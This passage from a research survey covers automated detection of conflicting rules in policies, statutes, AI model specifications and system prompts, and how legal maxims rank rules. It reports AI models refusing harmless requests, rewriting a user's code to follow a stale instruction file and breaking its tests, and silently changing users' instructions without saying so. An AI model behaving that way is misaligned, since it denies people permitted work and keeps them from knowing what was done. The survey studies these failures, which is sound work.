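Before large language models, researchers usually treated conflict detection as natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. These models are small and need very little computing power.

Sami and colleagues replaced the verifier with one of them, DeBERTa-v3-base. Its F1 was .611 on the local government's policies, .469 on the university's, and .330 on a third collection, of non-disclosure agreements, where a larger version scored .335. The paper's abstract gives .340 as the maximum for these methods, which matches only the results on the non-disclosure agreements. The best language model scored .840, .869 and .921 on the three collections.

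The NLI model almost always missed conflicts of authority and timing, which is a serious defect for anyone who wants to check authority. It classifies each pair of sentences in isolation, and "the Director approves closures" contradicts "the police chief approves closures" only if the reader knows that both rules refer to the final decision on the same street.

NLI can still be useful as one part of a system. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, combined an NLI model with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each gives a verdict and a confidence, and when the two disagree, their formula amounts to accepting the more confident verdict. They tested this on 50 documents that a language model had written for a fictional aerospace company, with contradictions added on purpose:

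| Method | F1 within a document | F1 between documents |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model alone | 51.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 75.3% | 46.9% |
| Both combined | 89.5% | 70.9% |

Only 16% of the contradictions that the NLI model reported between documents were real. The combination also missed some surprising cases, such as a pair in which one sentence subjected all joint projects begun after 10 April 2024 to a framework and the other exempted the same projects from it.

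People don't do especially well either. In a study by Mantravadi and colleagues, human reviewers noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases when they assessed documents with planted contradictions. They were also rating the prose for fluency and realism, so they might have found more if they had been looking only for conflicts. Still, an automated checker has to beat the human review that organisations can afford, which is seldom perfect.

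### Conflicts that nobody planted

Planted conflicts make it possible to measure recall, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. In the CLASH test, people took a clause and wrote something incompatible with it. GPT-5 mini does much the same when it invents a contradiction for the search, so the test may overstate how well CLASH finds natural conflicts. The scoring was also lenient in that Sami and colleagues usually didn't count it as a false alarm when CLASH paired a planted clause with a real clause other than its intended partner.

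The contracts provide a partial check because other researchers had labelled the contradictions in them by hand. But that test involved comparing contract clauses with a short list of standard statements, which is simpler than comparing every rule with every other.

Better evidence comes from the conflicts that were already there. Sami and colleagues had four models vote on reports that matched no planted conflict, then checked the remaining ones against the source documents. They also ran CLASH on 27 volumes of the US Defense Department's civilian personnel manual, in which they had planted nothing. They confirmed five conflicts. One is the clash between the re-employment list and the preference for military spouses. The other four are:

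- **The right to file a grievance (university).** Under one regulation, the university can dismiss staff who lack permanent status whenever it likes, "without the right to grieve such action". Another lets non-permanent employees file a grievance over the wrongful application of a regulation.
- **Pay rises (university).** Employees must be in pay status to receive an increase of any kind, yet the same regulation guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases granted while they were away.
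- **Forms (university).** Two policies name different forms for the same report of discrimination.
- **Bonuses (Defense Department).** Two volumes set different performance ratings as the condition for a bonus.

The grievance conflict concerns who may use a procedure. If someone were dismissed under a misapplied regulation, a personnel office following the first regulation would refuse to hear the complaint, while one following the second would have to hear it.

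Not all five clearly meet the definition of a rule conflict. An employee could follow both rules about forms by filling in both. A manager could follow both rules about bonuses by paying only people who satisfy both conditions, unless one of the volumes entitles everyone who meets its own condition to a bonus. Both pairs still deserve an editor's attention.

The discoveries show that CLASH can find natural conflicts, but nobody knows how many it missed. Its precision also looked lower than it had with planted conflicts. The review confirmed only two of the 30 candidates from the Defense Department's manual, whereas about 15 in 16 reports had been right when conflicts were planted in the local government's policies.

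### Judging a pair and finding it

Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) measured the two halves of the job separately in *Policy Central*. Policy Central is a system that one US police department is trying out on its written policies. It divides the department's documents, about 84 in all, into 19,737 pieces, which form roughly 195 million pairs.

The test has 302 pairs of passages, all from real department text. The passages conflict in 26 of the pairs and are redundant, similar or unrelated in the rest. The system offers two ways to search for such pairs.

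The Retrieve-Judge method resembles the basic design of CLASH. It finds the pieces of text whose embeddings are closest to a given piece, and a model judges each pair. The judge's prompt contains definitions, an order of decision, exceptions and five examples, so the prompt itself could contain conflicting rules.

The other method, Screen-Confirm, compares documents without similarity search. A reviewer chooses a document that Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has already rewritten as a list of one-sentence requirements. Haiku then compares each section of another document with the whole list. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, checks every pair that Haiku flags.

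The recall on conflicts was as follows:

| Method | When given the pair | When it had to find the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-Confirm | .885 | .615 |
| Retrieve-Judge | .731 | .418 |

Screen-Confirm recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts when it was given the right section and a list of only 16 requirements. With the full list, which averaged 614 requirements, it found 16. Of the ten it missed, Haiku's screening lost six and Sonnet mislabelled four. For Retrieve-Judge, Baker and colleagues estimated recall with the full list by multiplying the share of partners that the search retrieved, .571, by the judge's recall, .731. This assumes that pairs that are hard to find are no harder to judge than others.

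All these figures are rough because they are based on only 26 conflicts. Baker and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of .710 to .960 for the .885, and the same calculation gives about .43 to .78 for the .615. But the gap between judging and finding appears with both methods, and for redundant and similar passages too.

Judging whether a given pair of rules conflicts doesn't require an elaborate system. Llama 3.3, a freely available model, also recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts from a four-line prompt without examples. But when Baker and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with the larger Opus 4.8 in the final check, recall on given pairs fell to .423. They had tuned the prompt for Sonnet, so the drop may be due more to the prompt than to Opus.

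### Why similarity is a poor guide to conflict

Two of the department's rules set minimums of 20 and 16 hours for the same thing. They are almost identical in wording, and each is the other's nearest neighbour, so similarity search finds the pair at once. (Whether it is a true conflict is another matter, since an officer who does 20 hours meets both minimums.)

In another pair of rules, one forbids narcotics officers from ever wearing a uniform off duty, and the other requires a uniform on extra-duty jobs. A narcotics officer who takes an extra-duty job can't obey both. The rules have little else in common, and neither is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours, so a judge that receives only neighbouring pairs can't detect the conflict, however good it is.

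An embedding reflects a passage's overall topic, but whether two rules conflict may depend on a single number, a "not", or a group of people covered by both. The problem is worse in Policy Central because each piece is up to about 600 tokens long (several hundred words), and the conflicting rule may sit among unrelated ones. Redundant passages are much easier to find because they repeat each other's wording. The search retrieved 85% of redundant partners and 57% of conflicting ones.

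Baker and colleagues tried to fix the search with keyword matching, more neighbours and a second round of ranking. They also tried two of CLASH's methods, adding model-written context to each piece and searching with an invented partner passage. None of this helped much. The invented passages led to the right topic, but not to the right piece among the many on that topic.

CLASH compares single sentences, which probably explains part of the difference. The origin of the test conflicts may explain more. Invented contradictions are a better guide to other deliberate contradictions than to conflicts with a rule that another unit wrote years ago for a different purpose.

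The gap may be wider in practice than in these figures, because statements can conflict without sharing any terms, and Baker and colleagues tested only pairs that shared some.

Software faults, rather than difficulty with language, caused some of the losses. In the first full run of Screen-Confirm, the software lost 67 of the 127 related pairs before any model compared them, because it had overwritten parts of split PDF files, dropped short passages and cut off long batches. Repairing these faults raised recall over all three kinds of related pair from .260 to .354. Showing Haiku about 1,500 requirements at a time instead of 6,000 raised recall further, to .449. A permit office that buys such a tool should first check that the tool has received every page of the office's rules.

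### Labels made by machines

The conflicts in the police test were already in the policies, but models did most of the labelling. Haiku extracted statements from the policies, and a program paired them. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each pair, and Claude Opus then tried to refute the label. People checked only the disputed pairs, so if both models made the same mistake, it stayed in the test. Baker and colleagues have no figure for how often human experts would agree with the labels.

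The test was built partly with Haiku, and the deployed system also relies on Haiku to extract requirements. A kind of rule that Haiku overlooks may therefore be missing from both, and the test would not reveal the gap. In one known case, Haiku never listed "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week" as a requirement. The sentence reads like a description.

Baker and colleagues also improved their prompts and repaired the design on the same 302 pairs they used for the final scores. They acknowledge that this makes the absolute figures optimistic. The losses at each stage are more trustworthy because most have causes that someone could inspect.

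### What a search costs

Screen-Confirm compared one police procedure with two others, 885 sections in all, in 150 seconds for $1.60. Baker and colleagues project that comparing one procedure with the entire library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. Retrieve-Judge went through the whole library in under five minutes for $12.86, though it judged only the 4,807 pairs above a similarity threshold. In CLASH's last step, GPT-5.1 checked the local government's 490 candidates in 73 seconds, with ten requests running at once.

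The larger expense is the reviewer's time. When Screen-Confirm received the test pairs directly, it reported 57 conflicts, of which 23 were real, a precision of .404. About 9% of the test pairs were conflicts, and the share in a real library is far smaller. Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would fall to about .06 if conflicts were ten times rarer. A reviewer would then read about 16 reports for each real conflict, close to CLASH's rate of one in 15 on the Defense Department's manual. At five minutes a report, that is 80 minutes per conflict, still much less time than reading the library would take.

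When a search is repeated after an edit, Retrieve-Judge may retrieve different neighbours. A pair can then disappear from the report before anyone has confirmed the repair, and the number of reported problems can rise even though the policies have improved. Screen-Confirm compares everything again each time, so it suits a department that wants to fix a rule and check the result the same afternoon. Neither method can prove that a set of policies is free of conflicts. Screen-Confirm missed 10 of the 26 conflicts that Baker and colleagues knew about.

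### Conflicts between statutes

Unlike staff policies, statutes have courts that rule on their conflicts. *Clash-of-Leges*, by Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, collects 632 pairs of legal provisions that Italy's Constitutional Court ruled to be in conflict. The comparison pairs come from cases in which the Court rejected the challenge. These are hard examples because someone thought the conflict plausible enough to argue in court.

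On the Italian texts, GPT-4o had a precision of 89% but a recall of only 41%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a precision of 94% and a recall of 38%. When these models reported a conflict they were usually right, but they missed more than half of the conflicts even when given both articles. A much smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B, did better after training on about 1,000 of the pairs, with a recall of 65% and an F1 of 73%. On an English translation, the best small model had an F1 of 79%.

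Current systems should be able to beat these results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Italiani and colleagues told it to answer only yes or no, which left it no room to work through the articles. The kind of conflict also explains some of the difference from Policy Central, where judging seemed fairly easy. One Italian provision offered an easier way to settle certain disputes with the State but left out other public bodies, which violated the principle of equality. Finding that conflict requires working out what equality requires, because the provision's wording doesn't directly contradict another instruction. The models did better when the opposing text was an ordinary state law than when it was the constitution.

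Italiani and colleagues also tested search, but for cited articles rather than conflicting provisions. They removed the citations from articles and had several programs search for the cited articles among 20,000 others. The best method placed the right article in its first ten results only about a quarter of the time.

In China, officials review thousands of local and administrative rules a year against higher-ranking law, a task similar to checking whether a regulation has a basis in statute. Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 6,995 provisions for this task. Experts labelled conflicts over responsibility, conditions, sanctions or definitions, and wrote a minimal correction for each conflicting provision. Training on the dataset raised models' accuracy by 72.7% relative to the baselines. A relative gain of that size would take a model from 40% accuracy to 69%, for example.

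In *TypedCSIP*, Liu and Tan (2026) also trained their model on the corrections. The model learns to detect a conflict in the original provision and none in the corrected version, which directs it to the few words that cause the conflict. This training raised the average F1 over the five categories by 0.9 percentage points with one underlying model and by 1.3 with another. The gains are small but probably real, since Liu and Tan registered their test in advance and repeated it 18 times for each model.

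The Chinese test has weaknesses as a guide to practice. In 452 of its 696 test cases, the higher law and the experts' correction also appear together in the training data, so a model may partly be recognising familiar material. Liu and Tan found that their improvement held up on the other 244 cases. The test also differs from a real collection of laws in that 82% of its pairs conflict.

The models were also given every one of those pairs, so they did not have to find the rules themselves. Liu and Tan's training improved their model's judgement of pairs but made it worse at finding them. When they used the trained model to search for the higher law that applies to a provision, the share of correct first results fell by almost 21 percentage points.

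## Do the instructions given to AI models conflict, and do the models notice?

A model that applies a city's rules also has its own instructions from at least three sources. The company that built it trains it to follow a specification, a document on how the model should behave. An operator, such as a permit office, adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any request. Then a user asks for something. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the specification and sets boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

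An order of priority can settle a conflict between an operator's prompt and a user's request, but not one between two instructions of equal rank in the same document. If the Deputy had put both R2 and R3 into the agent's prompt, the agent would have had two orders from the same person and no way to obey both.

### A stress test of model specifications

Specifications contain principles like "assume best intentions", which nobody can easily turn into formulas for a solver. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, therefore looked for conflicts indirectly. They reasoned that where a specification gives no clear answer, the models trained on it will answer in different ways. The test had four steps:

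1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Three models wrote user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. The models rewrote each request in two more versions, one slanted towards each value. After discarding failed attempts, the team had over 410,000 scenarios.
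4. Twelve models answered: five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, and one each from Google and xAI.

To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. It then placed every answer on the scale. The disagreement on a scenario $x$ is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v)$$

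where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, and SD is the standard deviation. If six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is where Zhang and colleagues drew the line for high disagreement. In a varied set of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether disagreement pointed to defects in a specification. They used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with it. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

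| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence, because the more the answers vary, the more likely it is that at least one breaks a rule. The last column is better evidence, because varied answers should make it less likely that all five fail. When all five do fail, there may be no answer that the specification allows. When the team sorted scenarios by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

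That makes disagreement a good way to choose which scenarios to read first. It doesn't prove a defect, because even at the high end, at least one model passed in about nine out of ten scenarios. The figures also depend heavily on the judges. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out established science.

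### A contradiction in the Model Spec

Zhang and colleagues read some of the flagged scenarios and found that "assume best intentions" often conflicted with the safety principles. Suppose a user asks for technical information that would help a researcher but could also help someone do harm, and the Model Spec's section on restricted content doesn't mention it. Providing the information breaks the safety principles because of the possible harm, but refusing breaks "assume best intentions" because the user may well have a legitimate purpose.

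This conflict is looser than the one between R2 and R3, because a partial answer that left out the dangerous details might satisfy both principles, depending on how much help good faith requires. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification, which did not list these risks, so a model could not tell whether the content was restricted.

Looking only for disagreement between models can also miss conflicts in their instructions. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Their refusals fit the specification's requirement of factual accuracy, but not its principle that a model should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

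### Other reasons why models disagree

Models can also diverge because their training differs. Zhang and colleagues name training data, as well as the specifications, as a possible source of the differences between companies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared one leading model from each of six developers on identical prompts. When pressed to go against their trained values, the models differed in how far they moved and in the kind of response they gave. Such differences could produce a high disagreement score even if every specification were consistent.

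The link to defects became stronger when Zhang and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, which removed the differences between companies. But models that share a specification can still differ in size, training and safeguards, so they can disagree even when the specification doesn't contradict itself, as two examples show. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often disagreed about biology, mainly because Opus had an additional safety filter, which blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. In another scenario, a user wanted code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, and larger models refused while smaller ones helped.

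The design of a test can exaggerate disagreement too. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values and let them answer "equal" or "depends". These two options made up between 48% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. A test that forced the models to pick a side would have recorded preferences they may not have. The stress test is less prone to this problem because its models could answer freely, but its scenarios did push them to choose.

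A high score is therefore a reason to read the specification, but a reader can establish a defect only by identifying two principles and a request on which they conflict. A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on specifications that differ only in one disputed passage and test whether the disagreement goes away.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has since rewritten much of the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America, the new version also updates the explanation of how to resolve conflicts between instructions and drops much of the detailed style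 guidance.

Having fewer detailed rules leaves fewer sentences that can contradict each other, but the values can still conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the old and new texts, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the five values "frequently in conflict" and finds the order of priority basically unchanged. The researcher's request for risky information would still create a conflict between faithfulness to the user's intent and harm minimisation.

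One change does affect a conflict directly. The rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions used to rank at the top level, which users can't override. It is now a user-level rule, so a user's explicit instruction overrides it. Under the new text, models should also ask for clarification when they need it and, if a request is ambiguous, cover the possible meanings where they can. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which the stress test was built from.

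The stress test's percentages apply to the 2025 text and the models of that time, not to the new version. The new text is not yet a reliable guide to behaviour either. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. A repeat of the test could now cover several companies, because developers around the world have begun to publish specifications. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports this trend and adds that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

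### Contradictions inside a system prompt

An operator can't edit the developer's specification, but it can check its own system prompt. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) presents a method for checking system prompts and applies it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system prompt of version 2.1.50 was 1,490 lines long.

Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by type (mandate, prohibition, guidance or information) and by scope, meaning the topics or tools it governs. Five rules define what counts as a problem, such as a mandate and a prohibition that cover the same thing. Applying every rule to every pair of blocks would take about 15,680 checks, but most pairs share no scope or have labels that can't clash, and filtering these out left between 100 and 200.

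The analysis found 21 problems, which Mason calls interference patterns:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list tool; never use it when committing code |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places, in different words |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Advice to do things in parallel sits beside a procedure with a fixed order |
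| Unstated dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, and a general rule bans the usual way around them |

All four contradictions concern TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a task list. The general instructions tell the agent to "ALWAYS use" it, but the instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history) tell it to "NEVER use" it. An agent that is committing code has to break one of them. Mason rates these contradictions as critical, the highest of three grades, meaning they are guaranteed to cause incorrect behaviour.

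That rating seems too high. Most people would read the ban as an exception to the general instruction, and a model may well do the same. The pair still meets the definition of a rule conflict because the prompt never states the exception, but the likely result is a missing to-do list. Mason examined only the text, not the agent at work. Some of the overlaps may matter more in the long run. The three versions of the file-reading rule agree today, but someone who edits one and forgets the others will create a conflict, much as the city did with R2 and R3.

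By Mason's count, a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 patterns by comparing labels and scopes, without a language model. But it would first need the labels, which a person wrote. Mason was the only labeller, and the 21 patterns were both the method's findings and the standard for checking them, so its precision and recall have not been measured.

Mason also had a series of language models read the prompts of Claude Code and two rival agents and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings for 27 cents. According to an October 2026 correction, nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding, so the share of real problems is unknown. At least one is easy to confirm. The prompt for Google's Gemini CLI required a sentence of explanation before every tool use, but it also required output under three lines and prohibited narrating tool use. The agent can't follow all of these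 instructions in a task that needs several tools.

### Detecting a conflict without mentioning it

Mason argues that a model carrying out contradictory instructions can't also detect the contradiction, because the judgement that lets it carry on also hides the problem. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test this. The researchers wrote 100 tasks, such as drafting an email or a travel plan, and used GPT-4o to add detailed requirements and then others that contradicted them. One email had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results.

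When He and colleagues asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict, the best did well, with average F1 scores of 91.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 87.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84.9% for GPT-4o. They then gave models the conflicting instructions as ordinary tasks. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about conflicts most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked what the user wanted in 36% of cases, and in the other 9% it chose a solution and explained that it had done so.

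Mason's claim is therefore too strong. A model that doesn't mention a conflict while working can still detect it if someone asks about it separately.

A model that doesn't mention a conflict still has to choose which requirement to follow, and the order of the requirements influences its choice. In the three kinds of conflict that He and colleagues examined for this effect, models were more likely to follow a requirement that came later in the instruction. If that also holds for permit rules, an agent whose prompt lists R3 and then R2 would be more likely to approve the street fair on day 4 than one whose prompt lists R2 first, even though nobody in the office would have decided that the order should matter.

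The obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them before it starts. He and colleagues tried this on instructions with one conflict and on instructions with none:

| Model | Silent about a conflict, normally | Silent about a conflict, with the added prompt | Asks about a conflict that doesn't exist, with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 4% | 40% |
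| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 4% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 16% | 22% |

The prompt nearly eliminated silence in the GPT models, but it also led them to question many instructions that had no conflict. If one in 20 of an office's instructions contained a conflict, then out of 1,000 instructions, GPT-4o would correctly question 48 of the 50 with conflicts and needlessly question 380 of the 950 without. Only about one in nine of its queries would identify a real conflict, and staff would soon stop reading them.

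### Newer models

The four models in that table date from 2024, and the newest model in ConInstruct, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. More recent tests suggest that models still often don't mention conflicts, but that this varies a lot between systems.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave models two opposing roles of equal rank, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, and then asked an ordinary question, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses. When asked whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When answering the ordinary question, they didn't mention it in 50% of responses and said outright that the roles were incompatible in only 7%. They took one side in 45%. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned one way. When the roles were buyer and seller, most apparent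 compromises favoured the buyer.

Lee and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized models, several no newer than those in ConInstruct. The more recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned the conflict unprompted more often than the others. Conflicts between roles are also vaguer than conflicts between rules, and a user may not need to hear about every tension between two points of view.

Coding agents offer a closer parallel to an office with an outdated policy. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small software projects. Each project had an instruction file that specified one convention, while the existing code followed another. Claude Code pointed out the mismatch in 79 of 80 runs but then followed the outdated file. In 20 of its 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI went further and changed the existing code to match the outdated file. The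 project then failed its own tests in 17 of those 20 runs.

Reporting a conflict is thus of limited use if the agent carries on before anyone can reply. A single sentence in the user's own instructions, giving the existing code precedence, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting altogether. The sentence worked because the user already knew which source was right. The Deputy could write a similar one for R2 and R3, but only after finding out that they conflict.

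Models can also depart from a user's instructions without saying so when those instructions contain no conflict. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models clear and lawful business tasks, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than any in ConInstruct, changed or weakened the instructions without flagging it in 62 of 145 tasks. An office would not catch these changes by checking its prompt for contradictions, so somebody has to compare the output with the instructions.

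A separate check before deployment is the better option for the prompt itself, since models detect conflicts well when asked to look for them. The check need not be repeated for every case. Mason recorded 49 sessions of Claude Code and found that, apart from details such as the date and the working folder, the structure of the system prompt changed only when Anthropic released a new version. Users' requests differ each time, so an office still depends on the model to point out any conflicts they create and wait for an answer.

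## Which rule should prevail, and do AI models apply that order?

A solver can prove that R2 and R3 conflict, but it can't determine which the city should follow. According to Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen came to accept late in life that two valid rules can contradict each other, and that whether anyone can resolve the contradiction depends on what the legal system provides, not on logic.

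### Three maxims

Lawyers traditionally use three maxims, which they still cite in Latin:

| Maxim | Latin name | Result for the street fair |
|---|---|---|
| The higher rule prevails over the lower | *lex superior* | R3, because an ordinance ranks above a department policy |
| The later rule prevails over the earlier | *lex posterior* | R2, because it dates from 2024 and R3 from 2021 |
| The more specific rule prevails over the more general | *lex specialis* | R2, because it covers only complete, paid applications and R3 covers all of them |

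R3 prevails, even though two of the three maxims favour R2. In American law, rank normally takes priority over both date and specificity, as Suber explains in *Amendment by Implication*, a chapter on how new law displaces old.

A legislature can repeal its own statutes, so when it passes one that contradicts an older one, courts presume that it changed its mind. The department can't repeal an ordinance, so its 2024 policy is no evidence that the council changed its mind about the 10-day wait. According to the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a United Nations study, specific rules are preferred because they often suit the circumstances better and reflect what the parties intended. But however well R2 suits complete applications, the department had no power to shorten the council's wait. The result would be different if the ordinance had given it that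 power.

Suber reports that American courts try to reconcile two statutes before choosing between them, and the International Law Commission recommends the same for treaties. The city could reconcile R2 and R3 by changing its software so that approval and issue no longer happen with one click. It would then not need a maxim to choose between the two rules.

Until the city changes the software, the Deputy should follow R3 and approve on day 10 or later. Suber notes that a later statute displaces an earlier one only to the extent that they conflict. By the same reasoning, R2's 5-day deadline lapses, but the department still has to approve a complete, paid application. The department should also correct its policy, or the old deadline will mislead the next person or model that reads it.

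### When the maxims clash

Suppose instead that both rules are ordinances. In 2021 the council required a 10-day wait for street fairs. In 2024 it required a decision on every public event within 5 days, without mentioning the earlier ordinance. Rank no longer determines which rule prevails. The 2024 rule is later, but the 2021 rule is more specific.

This case has no settled answer. Suber concludes that a court may apparently favour either rule on independent grounds. The International Law Commission also found that date and specificity cannot be ranked against each other in general, so the choice depends on the context. Its considerations include the purpose of the rule that would give way and the effect on third parties. If the council created the 10-day wait so that neighbours could object, that is a reason to keep it for street fairs. If the wait only gave clerks time to copy paper files,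 the case for the 2024 deadline is stronger.

A maxim can also fail to resolve a conflict. Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, gives the example of one rule that forbids stopping a car in front of a military base and another that requires stopping at red lights. At a red light in front of a base, a driver can't obey both. Neither rule is more specific, because each covers many places that the other doesn't. Comparing dates doesn't help when two rules take effect at the same time. Suber cites a Colorado case in which voters had adopted two irreconcilable constitutional amendments simultaneously. The court gave priority to the one with more votes.

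Such problems also arise between treaties. According to the International Law Commission, *lex posterior*, the rule that the later law prevails, works best when both treaties belong to the same field and pursue similar aims. In the Swordfish case, a dispute over Chile's closure of its ports to European fishing boats, the law of the sea conflicted with trade law. *Governing Conflicts of Law* (2007) concludes that preferring the later or the more specific rule could not resolve that conflict.

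Nineteenth-century jurists often treated *lex posterior*, the principle that the newer rule prevails, as a law of logic. Relac explains that legal theorists now reject this because a legal system could avoid contradictions equally well by always preferring the *earlier* rule. A programmer who builds "the newest rule wins" into a system is therefore making a legal choice and needs a legal reason for it.

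### Putting the rules in order

The legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson worked out what follows mathematically once somebody has ranked the rules. Their chapter, *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (in Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic*, 1981), starts with a set of rules $A$ and a partial order on it, where $a < b$ means that rule $b$ takes precedence over rule $a$. The order is partial because some pairs of rules may have no ranking. The ranking can be based on the powers of the bodies that issued the rules, on dates, on specificity or on cross-references in the text.

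A judge often needs several rules together to reach a verdict, so the method has to compare sets of rules. Alchourrón and Makinson work from the idea that a set is only as secure as its weakest members. They call a set $C$ strictly more exposed than a set $B$, written $C \prec B$, when $C$ is not empty and

$$\text{for every } b \in B \text{ there is some } c \in C \text{ with } c < b.$$

For the original R2 and R3, the method has three steps:

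1. Find the largest sets of rules that are consistent given the facts. For a complete, paid application, and leaving aside R1 and R4, these are $\{R2\}$ and $\{R3\}$.
2. Compare the sets. Since $R2 < R3$, the set $\{R2\}$ is strictly more exposed.
3. Keep the set that is less exposed than all its rivals, which is $\{R3\}$.

If nobody has ranked the two rules, step 2 gives no result and the conflict remains. The two ordinances are in this position unless somebody finds a reason to rank one above the other. The judge can add a ranking, but either order would be mathematically valid. Alchourrón and Makinson still see an advantage in this method, because the judge can rank one pair of rules at a time and give a reason for each ranking, which is easier than choosing between two large sets at once.

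Even a complete ranking may not settle a conflict. If we add R5, a guideline that stallholders should display their prices, and rank it below both R2 and R3, the largest consistent sets become $\{R2, R5\}$ and $\{R3, R5\}$. $\{R3, R5\}$ would prevail only if $\{R2, R5\}$ contained a rule ranked below R5, and it doesn't. So neither set prevails, even though R3 outranks R2 and R5 is irrelevant to their conflict.

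Alchourrón and Makinson also describe a second method, called delivery, which asks about a verdict directly. The code delivers a verdict if some set of rules implies it and every set that implies the opposite is strictly more exposed. They prove that the verdicts delivered are exactly those that follow from the set

$$N = \{a \in A : \text{every inconsistent } C \subseteq A \text{ contains some } c < a\}.$$

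In the example with R5, every inconsistent set contains both R2 and R3. R3 belongs to $N$ because R2 ranks below it, but R2 does not belong because the set $\{R2, R3\}$ contains nothing below R2. Delivery therefore gives the right verdict on the permit, but it also loses R5 for the same reason it loses R2.

In another of the chapter's examples, a country's fundamental laws on the rights of arrested people contradict each other, and delivery then also discards the country's minor rules about pets in public places. Alchourrón and Makinson consider this contrary to common sense. They propose selecting the rules relevant to the case first and applying the order only to those, but they do not define relevance. A city that automated this method would therefore still need a reliable way to find the relevant rules, the step at which language models that look for conflicts perform worst.

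### Comparing arguments

Defeasible logic resolves a conflict without sorting the whole code into consistent sets. Its rules state what normally follows, so a stronger rule or a new fact can defeat their conclusions. Guido Governatori and others have applied it to contracts and regulations.

Take day 5, the last day on which the department can comply with R2. R2 supports issuing the permit today, R3 supports not issuing it, and the program has a ranking that places R3 above R2. To decide whether it may conclude "do not issue", the program works as follows:

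1. It looks for a rule that supports this conclusion and whose conditions are true. It finds R3, since somebody has filed an application and day 10 has not come.
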